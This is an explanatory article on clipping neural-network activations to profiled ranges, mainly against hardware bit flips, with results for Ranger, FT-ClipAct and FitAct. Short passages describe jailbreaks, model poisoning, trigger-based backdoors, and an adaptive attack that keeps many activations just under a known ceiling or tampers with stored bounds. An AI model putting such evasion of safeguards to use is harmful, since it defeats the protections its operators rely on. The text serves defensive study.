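# Clipping activations to training-observed ranges as a defense against faults and adversarial inputs

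## What clipping activations means and what it is meant to stop

Activation clipping is a protective measure for neural networks, the layered programs behind most current systems that recognize images or produce text. An engineer runs a trained network on ordinary data, records the range of its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and adds a rule that forces later activations back into that range. The network needs no retraining, and the rule takes only a comparison or two per number. Researchers studying hardware faults, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks arrived at the idea separately, and their terms differ. Some hardware papers use "clipping" to mean replacing a bad number with zero, while other work uses it to mean trimming the number to a limit. Range restriction is the broader term for any rule that changes values outside a chosen range.

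### Inside a network

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. In an image network, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, each later layer takes in the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives a score for each kind of object the picture might show. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers produce along the way are called activations, and they change with every input.

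Most networks also pass each sum through a simple function before handing it on. A very common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, x), so negative numbers become 0 and positive numbers stay the same. ReLU therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit. Some older functions do have an upper limit, such as tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2021) notes that tanh's limits are part of its definition, whereas a limit for ReLU has to come from observation. A ReLU network may process its whole training set without producing an activation above 3, and it will still pass on a value of 32,768 if one occurs.

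Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, pieces the size of a word or smaller. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small conventional network that works on each position alone. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting values and everything the earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and at the end the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.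 Whatever a layer adds to the stream, including a corrupted number, stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

### The rule and its bounds

The usual form of range restriction is clamping, which moves an outside value to the nearest bound. For an activation x, the clamped value is

min(max(x, low), high)

Clipping raises an activation *x* to *low* if it is below *low*, reduces it to *high* if it is above *high*, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The *torch.clamp* function in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, does this and lets the user omit either bound. Without a lower bound, the rule is min(x, high), which *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) applies near the end of an image network to make unfamiliar pictures easier to detect.

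The main alternative to clipping is zeroing, which replaces any value outside the range with 0. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for both rules, which treat values inside the range identically and differ only in what replaces an outlier. The argument for zeroing is that a value so far out is probably corrupt, so it may be better to drop it than to keep a large number in its place.

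The bounds come from profiling, which means running the network on sample data and recording the activations. Geissler and colleagues do this once, before the network goes into use, with images from the training set. They record the smallest and largest activation at each layer they want to protect. Each layer gets its own bounds because one layer's ordinary values may be many times larger than another's. Geissler and colleagues then run the network on test images with no faults present and check that every activation stays within its bounds. For Ranger, their tool for correcting hardware faults, Chen and colleagues set the upper bound to the largest value seen on a random fifth of the training data.

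A less cautious choice is a percentile bound, where the engineer sets *high* so that a stated share of the recorded activations, say 90%, lies below it. This bound is lower and catches more abnormal values, but it also routinely alters some ordinary activations. Both kinds of bound depend on the profiling data as well as the network. If the profiling data for a driving system had no night scenes, a large but correct activation on a dark road could count as an outlier.

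A range can also apply to a combination of activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a method called activation capping, which keeps the residual stream's component along one direction within its typical range. That component is a fixed weighted sum of the stream's activations.

### A flipped bit, step by step

Clamping can limit the very large values that a single flipped bit can produce. Many networks store their numbers in a 16-bit floating-point format, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. The power of two is the stored exponent minus 15. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. If a stray particle flips the top exponent bit, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

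Suppose the next layer multiplies this activation by a weight of 0.2. The product should be 0.1 but is now 6,553.6, so the sum in the next layer is off by 6,553.5. If the other terms in that sum are around 1 in size, they have almost no effect on the result. If the largest activation seen in profiling was 3, clamping turns 32,768 into 3, the product becomes 0.6, and the error falls to 0.5.

Clamping has cut the error down to a size that the other terms can outweigh, although 3 is still six times too large. More generally, if the correct value lies inside the range, the clamped value differs from it by at most *high* minus *low*. One bad activation can therefore shift the next sum by at most the size of its weight times the width of the range. In the example, that limit is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6.

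The top exponent bit is only one of sixteen. Here is what happens to the same 0.5 when other bits flip, with a range of 0 to 3:

| Bit that flips | New value | Error in the next sum | Value after clamping | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 6,553.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Second exponent bit | about 0.002 | about 0.1 | no change | about 0.1 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 0.1 | no change | 0.1 |
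| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.05 | no change | 0.05 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Of the sixteen possible bit flips, only one pushes this number above 3, and it does far more damage than the other fifteen combined. Clamping relies on this pattern, in which the few flips that push values out of range cause most of the damage.

The effect of a flip also depends on the starting value. An activation of 2.5 already has a 1 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit shrinks the number to about 0.000015. This is well inside the range, so clamping does nothing and the next sum loses 0.5. The same flip turns an activation of 1.5 into "not a number", which is neither above nor below any bound and needs a separate check. The result depends on the number format too. bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in machine learning, gives eight bits to the exponent, so flipping the top one turns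 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### Faults, unfamiliar inputs and attackers

A flipped bit is one of several things that can push an activation outside its usual range. Engineers call a temporary fault like this, which changes a value without damaging the device, a soft error. Geissler and colleagues list cosmic neutrons, alpha particles and electromagnetic leakage among the causes. A flip in the memory that holds activations spoils only one answer, because each new input overwrites that memory, but a flip in a stored weight can distort every answer until the system reloads the weights. Range restriction acts only on activations, so it can counter a corrupted weight only by limiting the oversized activations it produces. A wrong answer caused by a fault, with no crash or warning, is called silent data corruption.

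Even when the hardware works perfectly, an input can be out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets an object its training set did not contain. The network has no right answer to give and may give a wrong one with high confidence.

Errors can also come from inputs that somebody has designed to cause them. An adversarial example, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, is similar to an original sample but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. In an image, the change may be too faint for a person to notice. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get harmful output that the developers trained the model to refuse.

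An attacker may also tamper with the model instead of the input. NIST uses the term model poisoning for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters (its weights). Such an attack can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until the model receives an input crafted to contain a particular trigger.

These categories depend on who or what caused the problem, so identical physical events can fall into different categories. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates natural faults, which happen without human participation, from malicious ones. One of its malicious examples is a person who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past the software's security. The flipped bit looks the same as one caused by a cosmic ray, which is a natural fault.

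These sources of trouble differ in whether they can respond to the defense. Someone who writes a jailbreak or edits a model's weights can look for changes that clamping misses or that keep activations within the bounds. Cosmic rays and photographs of unfamiliar animals cause errors without any such intent. In computer security, Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts programming "Murphy's" computer, where things go wrong by accident, with programming a machine controlled by an intelligent opponent, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that such an opponent does this repeatedly.

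Defenses against random faults and defenses against attackers therefore need different evidence. For random faults, an experimenter can flip bits at random many thousands of times, count the wrong answers, and expect roughly the same error rate in service if the simulated faults resemble the real ones. A count of blocked attacks doesn't predict future failures in this way, because the next attacker can choose an attack that got through. A serious test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. In the worked example, an attacker who knew that the ceiling was 3 would avoid producing a value of 32,768 and could try to raise a hundred activations from 0.5 to 2.9 instead. With a weight of 0.2 on each, this would shift the next sum by 48 without any activation reaching the ceiling. Experiments would have to show whether a real input can move that many activations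 at once, but the clamping rule does not prevent it. NIST says more generally that most defenses have worked in practice so far but have not been proven to work, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

All these uses of range restriction assume that harmful values are unusually large (or unusually low, where the rule sets a floor). This assumption is reasonable for hardware faults. Chen and colleagues point out that most operations in a network are monotone, so a larger error going in tends to produce a larger error coming out, and a fault that changes the final answer has usually caused a large deviation where it began. Geissler and colleagues likewise trace silent data corruption mainly to bit flips that produce very large values. For unfamiliar inputs there is no similar arithmetic argument, so the assumption has to be supported by measured activations. It is weaker still for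 adversarial inputs, because the attacker can partly control how large the values are. Range restriction also assumes that ordinary values seldom fall outside the bounds, since restricting them would disrupt correct computation. Both assumptions need to be tested separately for each use, because support for them in one use does not establish them in another.

### Correcting, warning and resisting

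One aim of restricting activations is to correct a faulty value, or at least bring it close enough to the right one that the final answer is correct. Ranger takes this approach, relying on the fact that small errors inside a network often leave its answer unchanged. The measure of success is the share of faults that still produce a wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "masking" for repair that runs all the time, whether or not an error has been detected, and warn that it can hide a gradual loss of protection. For example, a clamp that trims the output of a failing memory chip could keep the answers correct for a while, so nobody would know to replace the chip.

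An out-of-range value can also trigger an alarm. Geissler and colleagues register an event whenever a value falls outside the bounds of at least one protected layer during a run. The system could then repeat the computation, switch to a backup or stop, without having to alter the value. The alarm's usefulness depends on how many real errors it misses and how often it goes off without one. Detection and repair can succeed or fail independently, so Geissler and colleagues give each its own term in their estimate of risk, which also weights each type of fault by the harm it would do. ReAct falls somewhere between detection and repair, because it changes the activations but only so that a later score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones more cleanly.

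Resisting an attacker is a harder standard than tolerating random faults, because the defense is judged by the worst result a well-informed opponent can cause. A good average over random faults is little evidence of how it will do on that measure. The defense also needs protection itself, which Avižienis and colleagues require for every kind of fault tolerance. Someone who can rewrite a model's weights may also be able to raise the stored bounds or delete the clamping step. If the tampering happened before profiling, the recorded range describes the tampered model.

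## Correcting random bit flips in image networks

Range restriction for hardware faults began as a way to detect them. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) flipped bits in a simulated chip while it classified images. The flips that changed the answer had usually produced an abnormally large activation first, so the team built a detector for such values. Two of its members, Li and Pattabiraman, later worked with Chen on Ranger, which clips the value and continues the computation.

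### Large values as a symptom

Li and colleagues studied accelerators, chips designed for the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's computation. They ran four image classifiers in a simulator and flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each hardware component. They counted a run as silent data corruption if the fault changed the network's top label.

Most faults did not change the label. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small patch of the image, so both often erase a corrupted value. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, 84% of the faults disappeared this way before they reached the last layer. With floating-point numbers, the flips that did change the label were in the high exponent bits, and a change from 0 to 1 was more dangerous than a change from 1 to 0. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point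 numbers, 80% of the corrupted values that led to a wrong label lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones.

Li and colleagues built the detector by recording each layer's range on representative inputs and widening it by 10% at both ends to reduce false alarms. The computer that controls the accelerator then checks each layer's output against that range. Across 180,000 injected faults, the detector caught 92.5% of those that would have changed the label.

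Li and colleagues also report a precision of 90.21%, which they define as one minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but set off the alarm. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are genuine. Under their definition, about 98 of every 1,000 injected faults were harmless but set off the alarm. If 20 of those 1,000 would have changed the label, the detector would catch 18 or 19 of them, and more than four in five alarms would be false.

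An alarm requires a response, typically running the computation again, and a self-driving car may have only milliseconds to spare. Clamping avoids most of this delay. It may prevent the harm an outlier would have done, and it almost always leaves the answer unchanged if the outlier was harmless.

### Why a rough correction is usually enough

A clamp has no record of the correct value and seldom restores it. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect clamping to work anyway, based on which operations in common image networks are monotone. An operation is monotone if raising its input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. Multiplication by a weight is monotone, since an error of 10 comes out twice as large as an error of 5. ReLU and pooling are also monotone, as is batch normalization, a rescaling step that in a trained network only multiplies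 by one constant and adds another.

Suppose every operation between the fault and the output is monotone. If an error of 50 in one activation leaves the label unchanged, an error of 20 in the same activation and direction should too. Each activation therefore has something like a threshold, and only errors beyond it change the label. Clamping shrinks the error, and the fault becomes harmless if the error falls below this threshold.

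The argument does not establish the activation value at which an error becomes harmful. For some activations, that value may be well inside the normal range, so a clamp can leave a harmful error in place. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

Some operations break the rule. Local response normalization, an older technique that scales each activation according to its neighbors, is not monotone. Neither is the activation function Swish. The more important exception is the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. An error can then travel by two routes, and the two copies may partly cancel. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the function

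100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

where x is the size of the original error. An error of 0.9 comes out as −0.9, but a larger error of 1.01 comes out as only −0.01. By the time x reaches 2, the output error is 98. So the ordering fails for small errors and returns for large ones, which are the ones that matter most here. Chen and colleagues call such functions approximately monotone.

BinFI, a tool that searches for the bits whose flipping would change a network's output, is a reasonable test of the approximation. It flips a bit in the middle of a number, and if the output doesn't change, it skips all the lower bits, because under monotonicity they would have even less effect. If monotonicity often failed, the search would miss many dangerous bits. BinFI found 99.56% of the dangerous bits identified by flipping every bit in turn, and 99.63% of the bits it marked were dangerous. However, none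 of the eight models in the study had residual connections, so the result provides little evidence about networks that do, where the theory is weakest.

### How Ranger places its bounds

Ranger applies this idea by producing a copy of a trained network with clamping steps added. It does not need to detect a fault before clamping. Chen and colleagues released the preprint, *Ranger*, in 2020 and the conference paper in 2021.

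Ranger records the largest value that each activation layer (the step that applies ReLU or a similar function) produces on about 20% of the training data, then places a clamp directly after that layer with the recorded value as the upper bound. The convolutions, which do most of the arithmetic, usually don't need their own clamps because the clamp after the next activation layer limits any overly large values they produce.

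Clamping only at activation layers would miss faults that occur after the clamp but before the next convolution. In between, there may be a pooling layer, a reshaping step that rearranges the numbers, or a concatenation that joins the outputs of several layers. Without a fault, none of these operations can output a number larger than its largest input, so Ranger applies the earlier bound to them too. For a concatenation, the bound must be high enough to allow the largest value permitted from any of the joined layers.

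Chen and colleagues give an example in which a pooling layer sits between two activation layers, the earlier bounded at 10 and the later at 1,000. Pooling picks the largest of several numbers that are all at most 10, so without a fault its output cannot exceed 10. Suppose a flipped bit turns that output into 5,000. If the pooling layer has no clamp, the 5,000 enters the next round of multiplications, and the first check after that allows anything up to 1,000. Ranger applies the bound of 10 to the pooling layer as well, so it immediately cuts the 5,000 to 10, a value the next layer could receive from an ordinary picture.

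A single bound of 1,000 for the whole network would let through errors a hundred times the normal maximum of the earlier layer. Li and colleagues had measured similar differences in AlexNet, where the first layer produced values up to about 660 in normal operation and the last layer stayed below 16.

### Results on eight networks

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six image classifiers and two steering models, which predict a steering-wheel angle from a picture of the road. They chose ten inputs for each network and injected thousands of single-bit faults, with and without the clamps. They counted a classifier's output as wrong if the label changed. Steering angles are continuous, so they counted a steering model's output as wrong if it differed from the fault-free angle by more than a set number of degrees.

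| Network | Wrong outputs without Ranger | Wrong outputs with Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | about 34 times |
| Comma.ai steering model | 24.98% | 0.49% | about 51 times |
| Nvidia Dave steering model | 20.42% | 7.35% | about 3 times |

The percentages are shares of injected faults. They are not error rates for a network in everyday use, where faults are rare.

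For the classifiers, Ranger removed about 97% of the wrong outputs. This supports the monotonicity argument, since most of the harmful faults became harmless once the clamp reduced the faulty values to the normal range. It also suggests that, at least in these networks, a fault usually has to push a value outside that range to cause a wrong output.

Dave did much worse, and Chen and colleagues trace this to the units of its output. Dave gives the steering angle in radians, and one radian is about 57 degrees. If a clamped fault still shifts the output by 0.5, the steering angle is off by almost 29 degrees. In a model that works in degrees, the same shift would be half a degree, too small to notice. The clamps keep Dave's activations in range, but its output is so sensitive that in-range errors are enough to spoil it. A classifier tolerates such errors better because it only has to rank the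 right label first.

The clamps did not reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks, and they added 0.53% to the computation. Triple modular redundancy, a traditional protection that does everything three times and takes a majority vote, adds about 200%. Chen and colleagues also checked how often the clamps would change values when there was no fault. Of 50,000 images not used in profiling, five (one in 10,000) produced a value above one of the bounds, and clamping a value slightly above a bound removes only the excess. This rate applies only to new images similar to those used in profiling.

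In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues (2019) had suggested protecting against flipped bits by building the network with a bounded function such as tanh. Switching from ReLU to tanh requires retraining the network, whereas Ranger works on a network that is already trained. Chen and colleagues found that Ranger also prevented more wrong outputs than tanh did. One weakness of tanh is that it limits values only where it is applied. If a bit flips in the pooling layer just after it, the resulting value is not limited until the next tanh.

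Chen and colleagues also tried percentile bounds, which gave more protection but lowered accuracy somewhat. A designer might accept the lower accuracy for a network like Dave, where errors inside the normal range cause much of the damage, but the classifiers had little room to improve. FT-ClipAct, another hardware method from 2020, sets outliers to zero rather than to the bound.

In a further test with several bit flips per run, the unprotected networks failed more often, as expected, because each extra flip is another chance to hit a high-order bit. Ranger still prevented most of the failures. It clamps each outlier separately, so several large errors are not much harder to handle than one. Several errors within the normal range could still add up, because clamping does not change them.

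### How far the numbers carry over

Ten inputs per network is a small sample. Thousands of faults give a precise failure rate for those ten images, but an error changes the label more easily when the network barely classifies the image correctly. The averages could be different on a set with more such images.

The starting rate of 14.92% is also high. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) gathered estimates of how often a low-level fault reaches a network's output in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. The numerical estimates ranged from about 0.09% to 1.6%, but they are hard to compare because they came from studies that used different networks, fault models and number formats. The number format alone can change the rate substantially. In the 2017 experiments, AlexNet's failure rate was 0.38% with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 7.19%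 with a 32-bit fixed-point format, which reserves a set number of bits for the whole-number part.

That fixed-point format had 21 bits for the whole-number part, far more than the network needed. Flipping the highest of them changes a value by about a million. In another 32-bit format, with only five whole-number bits, a flip changes a value by at most 16 unless it hits the sign bit, so the format itself acts as a crude range restriction. AlexNet's failure rate with that format was about 240 times lower.

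A narrower number format also leaves fewer errors for clamping to correct. Li and colleagues excluded the two narrowest formats from their detector test because faults in those formats did not produce values that stood out. They also excluded ConvNet, a five-layer network in which even modest errors could change the label. Range restriction is most useful when the number format allows values far beyond anything the network normally produces. Choosing a narrower format may give much of the same protection, and a range check will not detect the errors that remain.

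### Memory, repeated faults and the last layer

Ranger's experiments inject faults into the circuits that do the arithmetic, on the assumption that memory is protected by an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a flipped one. This assumption is common in the field and often fair for a computer's main memory. It is more doubtful for accelerators, which keep weights and activations in many small buffers close to the arithmetic units. Li and colleagues warn that error correction for such buffers can have very high overhead.

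In a case study of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, most failures also came from faults in the buffers. For a classifier called NiN, faults in the buffers that hold the weights caused 3.9 failures per billion hours of operation (FIT), against 0.004 for all the arithmetic circuits together. The buffers are larger, so more particles hit them. The chip also reads the same stored value many times, so one bad weight can corrupt many activations. Clamping limits each corrupted activation, but the total error can still grow with their number, and a test that corrupts one activation at a time does not measure this.

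Range checks can still help with buffer faults. Li and colleagues included buffer faults in their detector test and estimated that the detector would lower the whole accelerator's failure rate from 8.55 FIT to 0.35 with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and from 2.63 to 0.79 with 16-bit numbers. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, allows fewer than 10 FIT for the entire chip that contains the accelerator. Li and colleagues' estimates concern detection, so they only indirectly support a method that corrects the value and continues the computation.

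Assuming a single fault per run is much safer for cosmic rays than for defective chips. At 8.55 FIT, one accelerator would average more than 13,000 years between wrong answers. Faults are more frequent than that, because most do no harm, but two in the same fraction of a second would still be very unlikely. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Govindaraju and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturing defects escape testing ten times as often as industry targets allow, and that the chips then give wrong results without warning. A defect stays in the chip and may corrupt run after run. Ranger's tests with several flipped bits come a little closer to this, but they still treat the faults in each run as new.

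Ranger also leaves the last layer unprotected. That layer outputs the scores or the steering angle, so an error there goes directly into the answer. Clamping would not help much, because a wrong label whose score has risen to the normal maximum may still beat the right one. Li and colleagues found higher failure rates in the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet than in its earlier layers, partly because those layers directly determine the ranking. The sensible remedy is probably to compute the last layer twice and compare the results, which would add only modest computation because the layer is usually a small part of the total work.

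### Adoption in OpenVINO and later assessments

Intel built a version of the method into OpenVINO, its toolkit for running trained networks on ordinary hardware. According to OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision (“RangeSupervision”)*, the feature profiled a network on 300 images by default and added a clamp after each supported activation layer. The supported functions included Swish, one of the non-monotone functions from the BinFI study. Its non-monotonicity may matter little in practice, since Swish changes direction only once, at a small negative input, and larger positive errors still produce larger outputs.

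Intel's version was meant for flipped bits in stored weights, which the Ranger experiments had assumed would not occur. In an example from the documentation, a flipped bit in one weight disrupts an object detector's detections in a traffic scene, and the clamps restore them. The example shows the same rule correcting a fault in memory, though one image cannot establish a success rate.

The feature never got past the experimental stage, and Intel's developers marked it as deprecated. OpenVINO's *Legacy Features and Components* lists the tool that contained it as discontinued with the 2024.0 release. The same page recommends a replacement with "the same functionality" but doesn't mention range supervision. UBC ECE, the engineering department where Chen and Pattabiraman worked, describes Ranger as part of OpenVINO in *Transforming Hardware Faults in Machine Learning Systems*, but this and similar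 descriptions are best read as historical. The department also reports that the group expects the method to help with large language models.

The 2021 paper was runner-up for the best paper award at its conference and was among the IEEE's Top Picks in Test and Reliability in 2024. In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues write that people once believed neural networks were largely immune to soft errors, and that their own experiments showed a single fault could be enough to cause a safety violation. They still describe image networks as highly resilient overall, since only a small fraction of faults reaches the output. The faults that do reach it can make a network classify a truck as a bird.

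The retrospective repeats Ranger's original claims of a 3-to-50-fold improvement, no loss of accuracy and negligible overhead. Li and Pattabiraman helped create Ranger and offer no new measurements of it, so the retrospective does not replicate those results. The underlying finding, that large deviations are the main cause of wrong answers, has broader support within their own work, from the 2017 fault injections, the BinFI search and the Ranger tests. How much Ranger would reduce wrong answers on a different chip, with another number format and unprotected buffers, is much less certain.

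## Choosing the bounds and what happens to a value outside them

Ranger gives each activation layer one upper bound, sets it at the largest value seen in profiling, and clamps anything above it. Each of these choices has alternatives, which can give very different results. When Geissler and colleagues corrupted ten weights at a time in VGG-16, an image classifier, clamping out-of-bounds values left 53.5% of the answers wrong, while setting them to zero left 0.5% wrong with the same bounds.

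### How many bounds to store

The simplest option is one bound for the whole network, as in ReLU6, a standard activation function that caps every output at 6 and needs no profiling. In *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) tested five protections on five small image networks and found that replacing ReLU with ReLU6 gave uneven results. On ResNet18, accuracy fell by at most 13% when they flipped single bits in the weights, but by more than 35% when they put errors into the outputs of the chip's multiply-and-add units. Ranger and a similar method called Adaptive Clipper offered better trade-offs, and slowed the networks by at most 7.54% and 3.52% respectively.

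A single bound suits few networks because a bound high enough for one layer can be far too high for another, as in the pooling example for Ranger. In ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues recorded maximum activations ranging from about 1 in one layer to about 45 in another. Using a separate bound for each layer solves this problem and requires storing only a few dozen numbers.

The same problem exists inside a layer. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) measured the maximum output of every neuron in the second layer of VGG16 and found that these maxima varied widely. A single bound for the whole layer therefore fits only its most active neurons. If that bound is 20, a neuron that normally stays below 0.5 can jump to 19 without exceeding it.

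Finer bounds take more memory. In an image network, each filter in a layer produces a channel, or feature map, which is a grid of activations that records where in the picture some feature appears. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 neurons. At four bytes per bound, one bound for the layer takes 4 bytes, one per channel takes 256 bytes, and one per neuron takes about 262,000 bytes. Ghavami and colleagues found that per-neuron bounds increased memory use by 0.6% to 5.4% and running time by about 5% to 11% across three networks. Bit flips can also corrupt the stored bounds, so the team included them among the numbers it corrupted in its tests.

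*PACT* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared bounds per neuron, per channel and per layer in a small image network, and one bound per layer gave the best accuracy. The comparison didn't include injected faults, so finer bounds could still protect better. Better protection would have to justify using them, since they may not improve ordinary accuracy. In language models, the first token's activations may also need different bounds from the rest.

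### Where to put the bound

The cautious choice is to set the bound at the largest value seen in profiling. Clipping there changes nothing in the profiling data and probably very little in similar data. The weakness is that one unusual image can set the bound, and a larger sample can raise the bound but never lower it. Geissler and colleagues profiled on 143,000 images and saw no value outside the bounds on their fault-free test images.

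A percentile bound is less sensitive to a single extreme image, but it can clip many activations in each image because the percentile is taken over individual activations. In the layer with 65,536 neurons, a bound at the 99.9th percentile would change about 65 activations in a typical image. ReAct clips even more heavily, but its purpose is to detect unfamiliar inputs.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 activations for a typical image: 990 lie below 3, nine are equal to 4, and one is 10. All of them feed one unit in the next layer, each with a weight of 0.2. A bit flip then turns an activation of 0.5 into 32,768. With clamping, the choice of bound has these effects:

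| Upper bound | Error left by the fault | Normal values changed | Error on every fault-free image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 |

Lowering the bound from 10 to 3 removes almost three quarters of the remaining fault error, which occurs only when a bit flips, but it adds an error of 3.2 to the ordinary computation on every image. A real network may tolerate this added error if the clipped values carry little information, so an engineer has to test the bound as well as calculate it.

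Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, choose bounds by testing them against injected faults. Their method zeroes outliers and is meant for faults in the memory that holds the weights. It works like this:

1. Run the trained network on sample data and record the largest activation in each layer.
2. Replace each unbounded activation function with one that outputs zero above a threshold, starting with the recorded maximum as the threshold.
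3. For one layer, pick several candidate thresholds between zero and that maximum. For each candidate, flip bits at a series of fault rates and plot the network's accuracy against the fault rate.
4. Measure the area under each curve, narrow the search to the interval around the best candidate, and repeat until the gain is small. Then move to the next layer.

The area under the curve shrinks if the threshold is too low, because accuracy drops even at very low fault rates, or too high, because accuracy collapses early as faults increase. Hoang and colleagues found that the area peaked at a threshold below the observed maximum, so clipping at the maximum was not the most resilient choice. The best threshold depends on which fault rates the engineer includes, though. Including very high rates favors a tight bound, even if the device will almost never experience them.

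This search needs many fault injections for every candidate, so it would be impractical with thousands of bounds. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, can adjust them all at once. It calculates how a small change in each bound would affect a measure of error, called the loss, and moves each bound in the direction that reduces the loss.

PACT applied this idea to quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Choi and colleagues gave each layer a clamp with an adjustable ceiling α and trained α along with the weights. With k bits, each activation can take only 2ᵏ evenly spaced values from 0 to α, so the gap between values is α / (2ᵏ − 1). With four bits, a ceiling of 15 gives steps of 1 and a ceiling of 3 gives steps of 0.2. A lower ceiling makes rounding more precise but clips more values.

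The gradient of the clamped output with respect to the ceiling α is 1 for an activation at or above α and 0 for one below it, so only the clipped activations affect how training adjusts α. Choi and colleagues also add a penalty proportional to α², which pulls the ceiling down. If α starts very low, many activations are clipped and α becomes unstable, while a very high α may get stuck because so few activations reach it. They recommend starting fairly high and letting the penalty reduce it. With four-bit weights and activations, ResNet50 reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 76.9% at full precision.

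FitAct uses a similar penalty for fault tolerance. Ghavami and colleagues take a trained network, freeze its weights, and give each neuron a bound λ that starts at its observed maximum. They then train only the bounds to minimize

ordinary loss + (ζ / N) × (sum of all λ²)

where N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term resists any reduction that hurts accuracy, and the second lowers bounds that the network doesn't need. The training involves no faults. It relies on the assumption that the lowest bounds compatible with good accuracy will also give the best protection.

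FitAct zeroes outliers, and a sudden drop to zero gives gradient descent no useful slope at the bound. Ghavami and colleagues therefore use a smooth curve that follows ReLU up to about λ and then falls toward zero. One way to write it is

max(0, x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ))))

where a larger k makes the fall steeper. The formula printed in *FitAct* would do the reverse for a positive k, keeping large values and removing small ones, which looks like a sign error.

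In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Ghavami and colleagues flipped each stored bit with a probability of 3 in a million. ResNet50's accuracy was 95.03% without faults. With them, it was 84.81% using FitAct and 52.47% using FT-ClipAct, and Ranger gave almost no protection. This test was much harsher than Ranger's own, so the results don't conflict. At that rate, a network with ten million 32-bit weights would have about 960 flipped bits, whereas Ranger's main tests flipped one bit outside the weight memory. FitAct both gives each neuron its own bound and trains the bounds, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

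ProAct (Mousavi, Ahmadilivani and colleagues, 2024) combines these methods by using per-neuron bounds only in the last layer and one bound per layer elsewhere. This saves most of the memory that per-neuron bounds would need across the whole network. ProAct also trains the bounds one layer at a time, because training them all together can produce a poor combination. *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (Ahmadilivani, 2025) includes ProAct among several ways to harden image networks.

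### What replaces an outlier

Geissler and colleagues compared five ways to handle an out-of-range value. In the table, *low* and *high* are the bounds, x is the activation, and f is the feature map that contains it.

| Response | What replaces x when x > *high* |
|---|---|
| Clamping (as in Ranger) | *high* |
| Zeroing (as in FT-ClipAct) | 0 |
| Rescaling | (x − min f) × (*high* − *low*) / (max f − min f) + *low* |
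| Backflip | 0 if x > *high* × 2⁶⁴; 2 if x is between *high* × 2 and *high* × 2⁶⁴; *high* if x is between *high* and *high* × 2 |
| Averaging | the average value at the same position in the layer's healthy feature maps |

For values below *low*, zeroing gives 0, averaging gives the same average, and the other methods give *low*. This rarely matters here because ReLU already sets the lower bound at 0.

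Rescaling keeps outliers in order of size. If a feature map runs from 0 to 1,000 and the allowed range is 0 to 10, an outlier of 1,000 becomes 10 and an outlier of 200 becomes 2. Averaging relies on overlap between feature maps, since several filters often respond to similar parts of a picture.

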